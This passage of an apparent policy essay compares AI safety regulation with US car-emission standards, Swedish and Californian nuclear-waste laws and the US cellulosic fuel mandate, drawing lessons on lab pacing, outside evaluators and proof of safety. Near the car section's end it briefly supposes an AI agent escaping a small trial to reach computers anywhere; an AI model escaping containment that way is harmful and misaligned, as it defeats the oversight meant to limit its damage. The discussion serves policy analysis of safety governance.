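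Labs also asked for a common rule on speed. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever other labs did, and that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this. OpenAI then reached agreements with four outside groups in November. Outside evaluators can tell the public more about each lab's work, but they don't set a common speed.

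Not everyone wanted an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied one was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Economic theory supports the critics who fear that established firms would use regulation to protect their profits. The two-firm game and the German car makers' tanks both show that competitors can gain by agreeing to do less than the public needs. But the effect of an agreement between labs depends on what they agree to slow down. If they slowed the growth of model capability while continuing safety research, they would have more time to find a method. If they instead agreed on how little evidence of safety to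 offer, they would be doing what the German car makers did. Competition authorities would need to see the labs' safety work to distinguish the two kinds of agreement, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the labs.

The labs' proposals for new laws raise the same suspicion. Anthropic already does much of what its draft bill would require, so the law might cost its rivals more. Whirlpool had a similar reason to favour strict rules for refrigerators. This explanation fits OpenAI's proposed capability limits less well because OpenAI, like its rivals, can't yet give the proof they would require, unless it helps decide what counts as proof.

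## A standard set ahead of the technology: US car emissions from 1964 to 1981

In December 1970 the US Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which ordered car makers to cut three pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years. No car on sale could meet the new limits. Two of the limits took effect five and six years late, and Congress relaxed the third. Johnson calls the Act probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, and it is a useful precedent for ordering AI labs to do something they don't yet know how to do. Before the law passed, the car makers could have reduced pollution sooner than they did.

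### An agreement that nobody should go first

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, showed that car exhaust was a major cause of Los Angeles smog. The American car makers formed a joint research committee in 1955. In 1957 the committee's researchers reported that catalytic converters, which other industries already used, were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from exhaust. But they warned against expecting converters on cars soon, because the devices ran hot, took up space, warmed up slowly and stopped working when exposed to the lead in petrol. Dexter (1979) quotes their paper in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation.

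The companies also agreed in 1955 to share their emission-control inventions without charging royalties. This could spread a good device quickly, but it left the inventor with little reward except the publicity of being first. The companies soon tried to remove that too. *Before the Muskie Act*, a timeline on the car-history website Ate Up With Motor, quotes their internal records. In 1958 their engineering committee wanted the companies to announce any device jointly and adopt it on the same date, so that none gained "competitive publicity advantages". When Chrysler announced in 1962 that it would test a set of engine adjustments on cars in California, the others privately accused it of breaking the policy.

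Under California's technology-following rule, no company had to control exhaust until a year after the state had approved two devices, which gave the companies another reason to go slowly. In January 1964 the committee adopted the goal of delaying compliance until the 1967 models. In March the companies told the state that they could not comply before then. Yet Chrysler's engineers had concluded two years earlier that their adjustments could meet the limits, and the company had already submitted them for approval.

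In June the state approved four devices, three catalytic converters and an afterburner, all from companies outside the car industry. In August the car makers announced that they could fit devices of their own to most 1966 models after all. Chrysler adjusted the engine, while the others also pumped air into the exhaust to burn more of the pollutants. According to Dexter, Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices and the other car makers' systems cost about the same. None of the four approved devices ever went into a new car, so the suppliers earned nothing from having brought the deadline forward by a year.

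The car makers had only partly worked out how to meet the limits, because their emission control systems did not last. When California tested 532 of the 1966 cars, more than half exceeded at least one limit. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which the state did not yet regulate, had gone up.

Customers did not press the companies to make cleaner cars. American car makers promised to fit all new cars from the 1963 model year with an early device, costing about $10, that fed vapours from the engine's crankcase back into the cylinders. Ate Up With Motor records that Ford then dropped it from most models for a time, except in states whose laws required it. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not pay more for cleaner cars, so the government had to shape the market.

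In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued the car makers for conspiring to delay emission controls. They settled in September without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether their agreement had slowed progress, and the judge sealed the grand jury's records. The memos are strong evidence that the companies meant it to slow progress, and the two-firm game shows why they would have gained. But the agreement also let American Motors and others switch to Chrysler's cheaper system in 1967 without paying for it.

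The settlement, a consent decree, ended the agreement and barred the companies from exchanging emission-control technology. This restored the reward for being first, but Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, finds that it also meant nobody knew how far the technology had come. The government needed that information in 1972, when it had to judge whether the industry could meet the limits in the 1970 Act.

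### The limits in the 1970 Act

Congress required the cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide starting with the 1975 models and the cut in nitrogen oxides starting with the 1976 models. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The table gives the main limits in grams per mile, along with the results for a Volvo that California tested in 1976.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
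|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls (approximate) | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Limits under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim federal limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit for California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Federal limit for 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The Act included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the Environmental Protection Agency could suspend the limits for one year if four conditions held. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest, the companies had to have made every good-faith effort to comply, and they had to show that effective technology was not available in time. Finally, a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with any other information the agency had, must not have indicated that such technology was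 available.

### How the converters work

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. In an oxidation converter, hot exhaust flows over a ceramic surface coated with platinum or a similar metal, which acts as the catalyst. Hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen there to form carbon dioxide and water.

Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment, because they become harmless by losing oxygen. A three-way converter adds rhodium, another precious metal, and deals with all three pollutants at once. This works well only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. With more air, the extra oxygen in the exhaust lets nitrogen oxides survive, and with less, there isn't enough oxygen to deal with the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The system therefore needs a sensor that measures oxygen in the exhaust and a small computer that keeps correcting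 the mixture. When the supplier Universal Oil Products proposed a three-way converter in 1973, chemists had known for some years that rhodium would work, but the car makers still lacked a durable sensor and a way to control the fuel precisely enough.

Lead ruins both kinds of converter. The researchers of 1957 had thought that inventing a lead-resistant catalyst was more practical than taking the lead out of petrol, but in December 1972 the government ordered that petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon be generally available by July 1974. The oil company Texaco doubted that it could get petrol with less than 0.07 grams to service stations, because unleaded petrol picked up lead on the way. A separate public health rule limited the average lead content of petrol to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975).

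Competition between car makers would probably not have produced unleaded petrol. No car maker controlled the fuel, and an oil company had little reason to sell a new kind before there were cars that needed it.

### Suppliers against car makers

Volvo asked for a one-year suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. At the public hearings in April, the car makers said the technology was not ready for mass production. Several catalyst makers disagreed. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason it would not last 50,000. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, replied that the test had used completely lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975.

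Later that year Engelhard announced that a converter had lasted the full 50,000 miles. Ford again objected to the fuel and oil used, and added that the test had not followed the official driving cycle. By then Ford had contracted with Engelhard for up to 60 per cent of the converters it would need.

Contradicting a customer in public was risky. Engelhard's officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped Engelhard as a supplier to punish it, while Chrysler said the reasons were economic. Dexter suggests that Engelhard could take the risk because it was large and profitable in other markets. Universal Oil Products, which was smaller and more vulnerable, won Chrysler's business.

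William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the suspension in May 1972. His evidence was thin, as Leventhal (1973), in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the ruling of the appeals court that reviewed the decision, describes. Car makers and suppliers had submitted data on 500 test cars. Only one met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had been driven for 50,000 miles. The agency therefore had to predict how the cars would perform:

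emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars as they aged, the EPA multiplied emissions at 4,000 miles by an average factor of 0.80, which meant that the cars would get cleaner. The National Academy of Sciences used a factor of 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams per mile at 4,000 miles would pass easily with the EPA's factor, at 0.24 grams, and fail badly with the Academy's, at 0.75. The EPA had allowed for one replacement of the catalyst, but the court found no explanation of why emissions should not rise.

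General Motors had mainly tested a different kind of catalyst, made from cheaper metals. The EPA used emissions data from GM cars without converters to estimate what those cars would have emitted with an Engelhard converter.

### A ruling on which mistake would be worse

In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to the EPA. It accepted that the agency could base a refusal on a prediction, since engineers could keep improving the converters until production began. But the agency had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and the court seriously doubted that it was.

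The court weighed the harm of wrongly refusing the suspension against the harm of wrongly granting it. An EPA official had argued that the agency should refuse, because it could still relax the limits if they later proved impossible, but could not easily undo a suspension granted by mistake. Leventhal answered that relaxing the limits late would hurt the company that had tried hardest to meet them. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM in 1972. Cars with strict controls drove worse, used more fuel and cost more, so if GM failed and the EPA then relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would have prepared unnecessarily to sell worse cars. Nobody expected the government to close the industry, since about one American job in seven depended on car production, so a company that foresaw the limits being relaxed had a reason not to get ahead of its competitors in meeting them.

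On the other side, the Academy had estimated that one extra year under the 1974 limits would have only a small effect on total pollution. The court concluded that wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than wrongly granting one.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his reasons. He feared that if the companies put converters on every car at once, shortages of parts and faulty assembly could stop production. He therefore set interim limits that would require converters on all new cars in California, about a tenth of national sales, and looser limits elsewhere that many cars could meet without converters. Every company would gain experience of making converters without risking its whole output. Even the looser limits allowed about half the hydrocarbons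 and carbon monoxide that the 1974 limits did.

Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the limits at their 1974 levels, but two competitors undermined their case. The EPA had certified that a new Honda engine met the original 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter. GM, which had seemed furthest behind the year before, testified that converters were ready. It had spent an estimated $215 million on them. Its cars also had the worst fuel economy of any American producer's, and with a converter to clean the exhaust, GM could tune its engines to use less fuel.

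Congress kept the interim limits. GM put converters on all of its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 per cent and Ford on 70 per cent. Less than five years after the Act, the industry was mass-producing a device that it had called unready in 1972, but its cars still did not meet the limits in the Act.

### Volvo, Saab and the three-way system

Car makers still had no proven way to meet those limits for nitrogen oxides. They held nitrogen oxides down by delaying the spark and feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine, which reduced power, wasted fuel and made cars drive worse as the limits tightened. Three-way converters were a possible way to avoid this, but in early 1975 GM's vice president for environmental affairs called them only "a theoretical possibility". That year the EPA's new head, Russell Train, delayed the original limits again, partly because converters might emit dangerous sulphates,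 a problem that never materialised.

In 1972 Volvo was the first company to ask for a suspension of the standards. In June 1976 California announced that a Volvo with a three-way system had met every limit in the 1970 Act. Its combined fuel economy was 21.6 miles per gallon, better than that of the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states.

Dexter finds that Volvo and Saab, which introduced the same system, contributed fairly little to the technology. Engelhard made the catalyst, and the German supplier Bosch provided the sensor, the electronics and the fuel injection. GM and Ford had more money, but the Swedish companies had more reason to go first. Wages in Sweden were rising fast and the krona had gained against the dollar, so their cars were becoming expensive for Americans. Both companies sold themselves on engineering, and improving it was a way to justify the price. California had also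 set strict limits for 1977. As small foreign companies, Volvo and Saab could not expect to get the rules changed in Washington.

Sales in California began with the 1977 models. Volvo planned to sell 10,000 of the cars and Saab hoped for 4,000, about half of its annual sales in the United States.

California's regulators used the Volvo results to urge Congress not to abandon the limits. A senior Ford engineer called their statement "half a press release", and some of the industry's objections were fair. The sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. The system worked only on four-cylinder engines and required fuel injection, which added about $150. It also used one part rhodium to five parts platinum, but mines produced the two metals in a ratio of one to 19, so fitting the system to every American car would have exhausted the rhodium supply.

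In 1977 Congress compromised. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, give the final dates as 1980 for the original hydrocarbon limit and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Congress also raised the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 gram to 1.0. GM and Ford introduced three-way systems on some 1978 cars in California, and GM planned to fit them to all of its 1981 models. Dexter thinks it quite possible that without foreign competitors, nobody would have shown that the system could be mass-produced, and Congress would have weakened the limits further. As with the iron mines, the pressure came from producers outside the local industry.

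The new system also gave customers the better performance they wanted, because GM could remove the controls that had been hurting it. Johnson finds that engineers kept using electronics to improve combustion through the 1980s and 1990s, long after regulation had made them start.

Some people doubt that the industry found the best answer. Many experts in the early 1970s believed that clean air would require replacing the piston engine, and Congress had expected the law to broaden the industry's research. The companies instead concentrated on converters, which let them keep the engines they had invested in. Chrysler's rival engine design, which burned a very thin fuel mixture, could not meet the tighter limits on nitrogen oxides. It is hard to know whether something better was lost, because a deadline gives companies little time to explore a wholly different engine.

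### Did the standards produce the inventions?

Lee and colleagues looked for the answer in 2,108 American patents on emission control that companies applied for between 1968 and 1998. They searched both by patent class and by keywords such as "catalysts" and "exhausts", and read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

expected patents = exp(β₀ + β₁ log C + β₂A + year effects)

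Here C is the previous year's spending on control devices, a proxy for the strictness of the rules, and A is the number of patents on all car technology. Including A helps separate a response to the rules from a general rise in inventing.

Patenting rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s when federal limits stopped getting stricter, and rose again in the 1990s when they tightened. The study finds a significant link between regulatory pressure and inventive activity. The focus of the work also shifted from catalysts before 1975 to the electronics that three-way systems needed, as we would expect if companies were responding to the rules.

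This is reasonable evidence that the standards increased the search for emission controls. It can't show that they produced the original idea, since the data begin more than a decade after the 1957 paper. Emission-control patents also closely tracked patents on cars in general. They were not significantly linked to foreign companies' share of the car market, but this is weak evidence against a role for foreign competition. Market share is a crude measure and would miss the effect of one small company proving that something could be done.

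Airbags give more reason for caution. In 1970 regulators ordered car makers to protect passengers automatically in a crash, with airbags in mind. Patents on car safety rose and fell in much the same pattern as those on emissions, but they did not get the requirement met. GM sold only 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 before giving up, and airbags did not return until the late 1980s.

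Gerard and Lave, in a 2002 study that Lee and colleagues summarise, attribute the difference to the regulators. The safety agency could postpone its own rule, so the companies had good reason to press it for delays. The EPA needed Congress to delay its limits, which made them more credible. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation assumes the companies could have developed both technologies in time, and that one may have been harder to develop than the other.

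The EPA's credibility was also limited, because the deadlines slipped repeatedly. But a company that did nothing would still have been in trouble, because each delay postponed only the final target and the industry had to improve on its existing cars in the meantime. The hydrocarbon limit fell from 3.0 grams to 1.5 in 1975 and to 0.41 in 1980. For nitrogen oxides, where the technology was furthest from ready, the government weakened the target itself.

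### What AI safety has in common with the car case

The car makers had no method ready for production, but the chemistry was known. The industry's researchers had identified the right approach, and most of the obstacles, 13 years before the Act. Some AI safety problems are at a similar stage. Labs can already reduce prompt injection and misuse, and they know many of the ways their safeguards fail. But no method for showing that a highly capable model is trustworthy has reached even the stage of the 1957 converter, which worked on the test bench but wasn't yet fit for sale.

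Anyone with the right equipment could measure exhaust. Ford and Engelhard argued about the petrol and the driving cycle, but neither disputed what counted as carbon monoxide. Makers of diesel engines later gamed emissions tests, but regulators could catch them by measuring the same gases on the road. Comparable tests are possible for prompt injection and many kinds of misuse, but not for a model's goals, so a supplier who claimed to have made those goals safe could not support the claim with a test like the 50,000-mile run.

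Outside suppliers could profit from converters because they could develop them without designing the engine. The same is partly true of AI safety. Another company could build and sell software that monitors an AI agent or limits what it can reach, but to change how a model behaves, it would usually need access to the model's weights or training, which the lab controls. Outside evaluators also need the lab's cooperation, so they may find it as awkward to contradict a lab as Engelhard did to contradict Chrysler. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving evaluators a right of access that the lab could not withdraw, much as the EPA used subpoenas to get test data from car makers and suppliers.

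The biggest difference with AI may be how much harm a delay could do. The court could tolerate a mistake because another year of slightly dirtier exhaust would do modest damage, and the industry could repair a faulty converter. The same reasoning would support interim standards and gradual introduction for everyday failures of AI products, but not for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because wrongly granting an extension could then do more harm than wrongly refusing one. Trying a risky technology in one place first also works less well for AI. A bad converter in California would not have damaged cars in New York, but an AI agent that escaped from a small trial could reach computers anywhere.

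## Rules that waited for a method: nuclear waste and cellulosic fuel

American car makers went on selling cars while Congress postponed its limits. Sweden and California were stricter with nuclear power in the 1970s. Sweden would not let new reactors start, and California would not approve new ones, until someone had found a way to dispose of the waste. Sweden's reactor owners had a plan within a year and eventually started six more reactors. California's condition has still not been met after 50 years.

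### Sweden's Stipulation Act

Spent nuclear fuel stays radioactive for so long that a Swedish repository has to isolate it for at least 100,000 years. In 1976 this problem helped the Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power, enter government with two pro-nuclear parties. Parliament passed the Stipulation Act in April 1977.

The Act covered reactors whose owners had not applied for final approval by October 1976. *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979), a summary by the industry's own KBS project, translates the main condition: before loading fuel, the owner had to show "how and where an absolutely safe final storage" could be made. The owner could plan to bury the spent fuel itself. Alternatively, it could sign a contract for reprocessing, which separates out reusable uranium and plutonium, and plan to bury the remaining waste.

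According to the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2017* (2017), owners had to go beyond general sketches and specify the form of the waste, the layout of the site and the means of transport. They also had to consider accidents and acts of war, but they did not need to have a site ready. The law did not apply to five reactors that were already loaded with fuel.

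Sweden's four nuclear utilities responded in December 1976, while the law was still a bill, by setting up a joint project called KBS, short for the Swedish for "nuclear fuel safety". The project could start from a government commission's recent proposal to seal reprocessing waste in canisters and bury it in rock. KBS published its first design in December 1977 and a second, for spent fuel that had not been reprocessed, in June 1978.

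The first design, KBS-1, relied on several barriers. A reprocessing plant would melt the waste into glass and seal it in steel cylinders, which would spend 30 years in storage while their heat fell by about half. Workers would then enclose each cylinder in lead and titanium, lower it into a hole 500 metres underground, and pack the hole with sand and clay. KBS assumed that the canister would last 1,000 years. After that, groundwater would reach the glass, but tests suggested that flowing water would take 3,000 years to dissolve one millimetre of it.

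The second design replaced titanium with copper, and by 1983 it had developed into KBS-3. AFP's *Sweden approves plan to bury nuclear waste* (2022) describes the current version. Iron casings hold the spent fuel inside thick copper canisters, and bentonite clay seals the canisters into crystalline rock.

### Whether the proof was good enough

In October 1978 the government refused to let two reactors load fuel. It accepted KBS's methods but found that nobody had shown a large enough body of suitable rock existed. The coalition soon collapsed, and the utilities went back to drilling.

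*"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, an account by the Swedish anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, reports that seven of the eight geologists who supervised the test drilling at Sternö in southern Sweden concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The boreholes had found cracks. The board of the nuclear inspectorate, made up mostly of politicians, nevertheless approved a part of the site where no cracks had been found because nobody had drilled there. *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, gives the same account and reports that people came to call the boreholes "political boreholes".

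A new minority government approved KBS-1 in June 1979. Four reactors received permission to load fuel based on KBS-1, and two more received it in 1984 based on KBS-3. Critics say the authorities accepted the proof because finished reactors were standing idle.

These are hostile accounts, but KBS's own summary confirms that the rock was the reason for the first refusal. The inspectorate's board argued in its defence that the rock mattered less as long as the other barriers worked. The campaign also concedes that the government broke no law, since it had the right to decide what counted as safe. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could rely on undrilled rock to show where storage would be "absolutely safe". *Nuclear politics in Sweden*, a 1979 article, also faults the plan for relying on uncertain data. The idle reactors gave the engineers a reason to work fast, but also gave the government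 a reason to accept the result.

Once the reactors were running, the owners had little commercial reason to improve the plan, but other laws required them to keep working on it. From 1981 they had to pay for waste disposal and draw up a joint research plan. The Nuclear Activities Act of 1984, which replaced the Stipulation Act, made them submit a research programme to the government every three years.

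### From a design to a repository

By the late 1980s the industry thought Sweden had rock suitable for a repository everywhere, but angry residents stopped it from drilling. *UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) visit to Sweden's radioactive waste facilities* (2026) reports that the Swedes told their British visitors what they had learned, which was that "you can't just turn up with a digger". The utilities' waste company, SKB, then asked which municipalities would like to find out how a repository might affect them, and eight expressed an interest. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, north of Stockholm.

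By then it faced a scientific dispute about the copper. Deep groundwater contains almost no oxygen, and SKB's safety argument assumed that copper corrodes very slowly without it. In 2007 researchers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm reported that water alone could corrode copper. If the reaction continued at a significant rate, canisters could fail much earlier than planned.

SKB had applied for permission to build the repository in 2011. In 2018 an environmental court advised the government not to approve it without more evidence about the canisters, while the radiation safety authority supported approval. The government approved the repository in 2022. Greenpeace objected that the government had ignored independent scientists' warnings about corrosion.

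Construction at Forsmark began in January 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *Construction of Sweden’s used fuel repository begins* gives the planned capacity as about 12,000 tonnes of fuel in 6,000 canisters. SKB expects to start burying fuel in the 2030s and finish extending the tunnels in the 2080s, according to its *Construction begins on Swedish Spent Fuel Repository*. The early work is all on the surface, because SKB cannot excavate rock until the regulator approves its safety report. Research also continues, and in June 2026 the government approved the next stage of the national programme, according to Regeringskansliet's *Regeringen godkänner fortsatt program för slutförvar* (2026).

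Finland is further ahead. Its Onkalo repository uses the same method, KBS-3, according to Power Magazine. In August 2026 the Finnish regulator found that Onkalo met the legal safety requirements. Its review had taken more than 250 person-years of work since 2000, according to STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026). The government granted an operating licence in October, the first in the world for a spent-fuel repository. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator must still inspect the site before any burial begins.

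The Finnish decision is better evidence for KBS-3 than anything Sweden had in 1979, because a second country's regulator examined the method at length when no finished reactor's start-up depended on the result. It does not vindicate the earlier approval, since nobody is building the titanium design or using the rock at Sternö. The case for safety still rests on experiments and calculations, because no one can observe a canister for 100,000 years.

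### California's moratorium

California passed its law in June 1976, days before voters rejected a more restrictive ballot measure. The law barred the state from approving a new nuclear plant until its energy commission found that a technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste had been demonstrated and that the responsible federal agency had approved the technology. As in Sweden, the disposal site did not have to be ready. The law did not stop the reactors already under construction at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

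In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed. That year, San Diego's electricity company gave up its plan for two reactors in the desert.

Two Californian utilities challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court agreed with them about safety but upheld the law, because states could still decide whether a power plant made economic sense. California had argued that plants with nowhere to send their waste could run out of storage and have to shut down, at their customers' expense. The court accepted this economic reason for waiting and declined to look for a hidden motive.

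Congress had meanwhile made disposal a federal responsibility, paid for by a fee on nuclear electricity. In 1987 it chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the choice, and the federal government stopped work there around 2010. It has since paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their spent fuel.

No company has built a new nuclear plant in California under the law. The law can't be the whole explanation, because high costs and weak demand stopped nearly all new reactor projects in the United States for decades. Its condition remains unmet, and pressure to drop that condition is growing. Davis Vanguard's *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647* (2026) reports that a bill to exempt federally licensed reactor designs was reduced in April to a study. One opponent of the bill argued that the country was "hardly any closer"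 to solving the waste problem than in 1976.

In *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, Penn (2026) reports that lawmakers now worry less about spent fuel than about meeting their clean energy goals. They passed the study bill in August, and the governor signed it in September. New Jersey has gone further. Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* describes how the state dropped a similar 1970s requirement for a disposal method before one was available, and now requires modern storage instead.

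### Why one law produced a plan and the other did not

| | Sweden | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to produce the method | The owners of the new reactors | In practice, the federal government |
| Who could do the research | The owners, through their joint project | Mainly federal agencies; utilities could not approve a method or open a site |
| What waiting cost | Finished reactors earned nothing | Utilities had to find other sources of power; federal agencies lost no revenue |
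| Who judged success | The government and its nuclear inspectorate | A federal agency, then the state's energy commission |

In Sweden, the companies that lost money by waiting for a disposal method could work on developing one. A Californian utility could have designed an excellent canister and still been barred from building a reactor. Even Finland's licence does not change this, because California's law requires American approval.

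The Swedish utilities also had good reason to work together. In the two-firm game described earlier, a ban costs each firm 60 and research costs 10. If research has a one in ten chance of success, neither firm invests when they compete. If they instead agree to both do research and share the results, there is an 81 per cent chance that both fail, so each expects to lose 10 + 0.81 × 60 = 58.6, slightly less than the 60 each is certain to lose if neither invests. Sharing makes research worthwhile because each firm benefits from the other's success instead of being harmed by it. The agreement has to be binding, because each firm would rather let the other pay for the research. The ban also has to be credible, or the firms would do better by agreeing to do no research.

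The method therefore came from cooperation under legal pressure. No separate Swedish teams were competing to find one, so we can't tell from this case whether competition would have worked better or worse. Finland's repository company also belongs jointly to the firms whose waste it will bury.

### A guaranteed market for cellulosic fuel

Congress tried a different approach with cellulosic biofuel, which is made from woody or fibrous plant material such as maize stalks and wood chips. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 guaranteed customers for the fuel, rather than barring a product until a method existed. Oil refiners and importers had to use a rising amount of the fuel each year or buy credits from companies that had used it.

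Factories had already made ethanol from wood during the First World War. A modern plant uses heat or acid to open up the fibres, enzymes to break the cellulose into sugar, and yeast to turn the sugar into alcohol. But nobody had shown that this process could work cheaply on a commercial scale.

Congress directed the EPA to lower a year's requirement to the amount of production it expected, if that amount was smaller. The table gives the volumes in millions of gallons, counted by energy content relative to ethanol. The last column shows approximate production registered for credits.

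| Year | Required by the 2007 Act | Required after EPA's waiver | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 (struck down) | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 (originally 6) | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 140 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 190 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | 250 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 310 |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 410 |
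| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 (originally 590) | 500 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | 560 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 670 |

The EPA set or revised the requirements for 2013, 2014, 2020 and 2021 after each year had ended, so the close matches in those years are not evidence of good forecasting.

The later figures also overstate the technology's progress. In 2014 the EPA decided that gas from landfills and some other waste could count as cellulosic fuel if vehicles burned it. This gas soon supplied almost all of the total, and companies already knew how to collect it. Production of liquid cellulosic fuel, which Congress mainly had in mind, was roughly 10 million gallons in 2017, compared with the 5.5 billion gallons set in the Act.

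### The 2013 ruling

For 2012 the EPA required refiners to use 10.45 million gallons of cellulosic fuel, although producers had registered none in the previous two years. The agency said it had considered both how much the industry was likely to produce and the aim of promoting its growth. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued.

In January 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington, which had sent the car-emission decision back to the EPA 40 years earlier, struck down the requirement. The Act required the agency to predict how much fuel companies would produce, so it had to aim for an accurate forecast and could not choose a high one to encourage investment. The court objected to the agency deliberately aiming high, though it did not demand perfect forecasts.

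The EPA had compared its approach to technology-forcing rules. The judges disagreed, summing up the agency's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." They said technology-forcing rules put pressure on the companies that could innovate, but refiners were only customers for cellulosic fuel.

### Why guaranteed demand was not enough

The guarantee had a price limit. In years when the EPA lowered the requirement, it had to offer refiners waiver credits that they could buy instead of the fuel. Before inflation adjustments, a credit cost either $0.25 a gallon or the difference between $3 and the wholesale price of petrol, whichever was larger. If petrol cost $2, a refiner could buy a gallon of it and a credit for $3, so it had no reason to pay much more than that for cellulosic fuel. (This ignores other credits and ethanol's lower energy content.)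 Producers could also claim a tax credit of up to $1.01 a gallon. The price and the tax credit together were generous, but a company could profit from them only if it could make the fuel at a moderate cost.

Many companies that tried to make cellulosic fuel failed. Range Fuels closed its factory in Georgia in 2011 after receiving large federal subsidies. Three bigger plants opened in Iowa and Kansas in 2014 and 2015, with a combined planned capacity of about 75 million gallons a year, less than the Act had required for 2010. One problem was that bales of stalks arrived with dirt and stones, which wore out or blocked equipment that had worked on clean samples. All three plants had stopped making cellulosic ethanol by the end of 2019.

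Bad timing contributed to the shortfall. The financial crisis made investors cautious just as the mandate began, and the oil price collapsed in 2014. The EPA did not settle the requirements for 2014 and 2015 until November 2015, which left producers unsure of demand. A steadier policy might have kept some companies in business longer. But it would not have removed the dirt from the bales, and it seems unlikely that it could have closed the gap between the 10 million gallons produced and the 5.5 billion required.

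Cellulosic fuel therefore shows that methods that look nearly ready can still fail. It was the kind of method that research could plausibly deliver, since everyone agreed on the chemistry and anyone could measure the output. Several companies had a strong financial reason to be first, but they failed to make a working process cheap and reliable.

### When waiting leads to a method

The Swedish law put pressure on companies that could do the research, had a promising idea and lost money every month they waited. California's law put pressure on utilities but left the solution to a government that lost far less from the delay. The fuel mandate fined refiners when other companies failed to produce the fuel. Congress was never going to stop petrol sales for lack of cellulosic fuel, so a waiver was the only realistic outcome.

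Lawmakers' intentions do not determine whether such a law produces a method or works as a ban. Sweden's Centre Party hoped to stop the expansion of nuclear power, but the country got six more reactors. A law that works as a ban is not necessarily a failure. If the harm is grave enough, lawmakers may prefer to go without the product indefinitely, and those who call for prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe accept that possibility. A ban of this kind should be judged by the harm it prevents and the benefits it gives up, whether or not it ever produces a method.

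The success of such a rule then depends heavily on who decides whether the required method has been found. Sweden's government wanted its reactors to run and accepted a weak proof. This mistake was tolerable because spent fuel can sit in cooled pools for decades, which gave the engineers time to replace the titanium, find a willing town and answer questions about the copper. A government that accepted a weak proof of safety for a highly capable AI model might not have time to correct its mistake, because the model could do serious harm as soon as it was in use.

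## Where missing safety methods can come from besides rivalry

Sweden's nuclear utilities worked together to find a way to dispose of their waste, and all of them could use the result. Frontier AI labs do most of their safety research separately, so each has to consider what it would gain from a discovery its rivals could copy.

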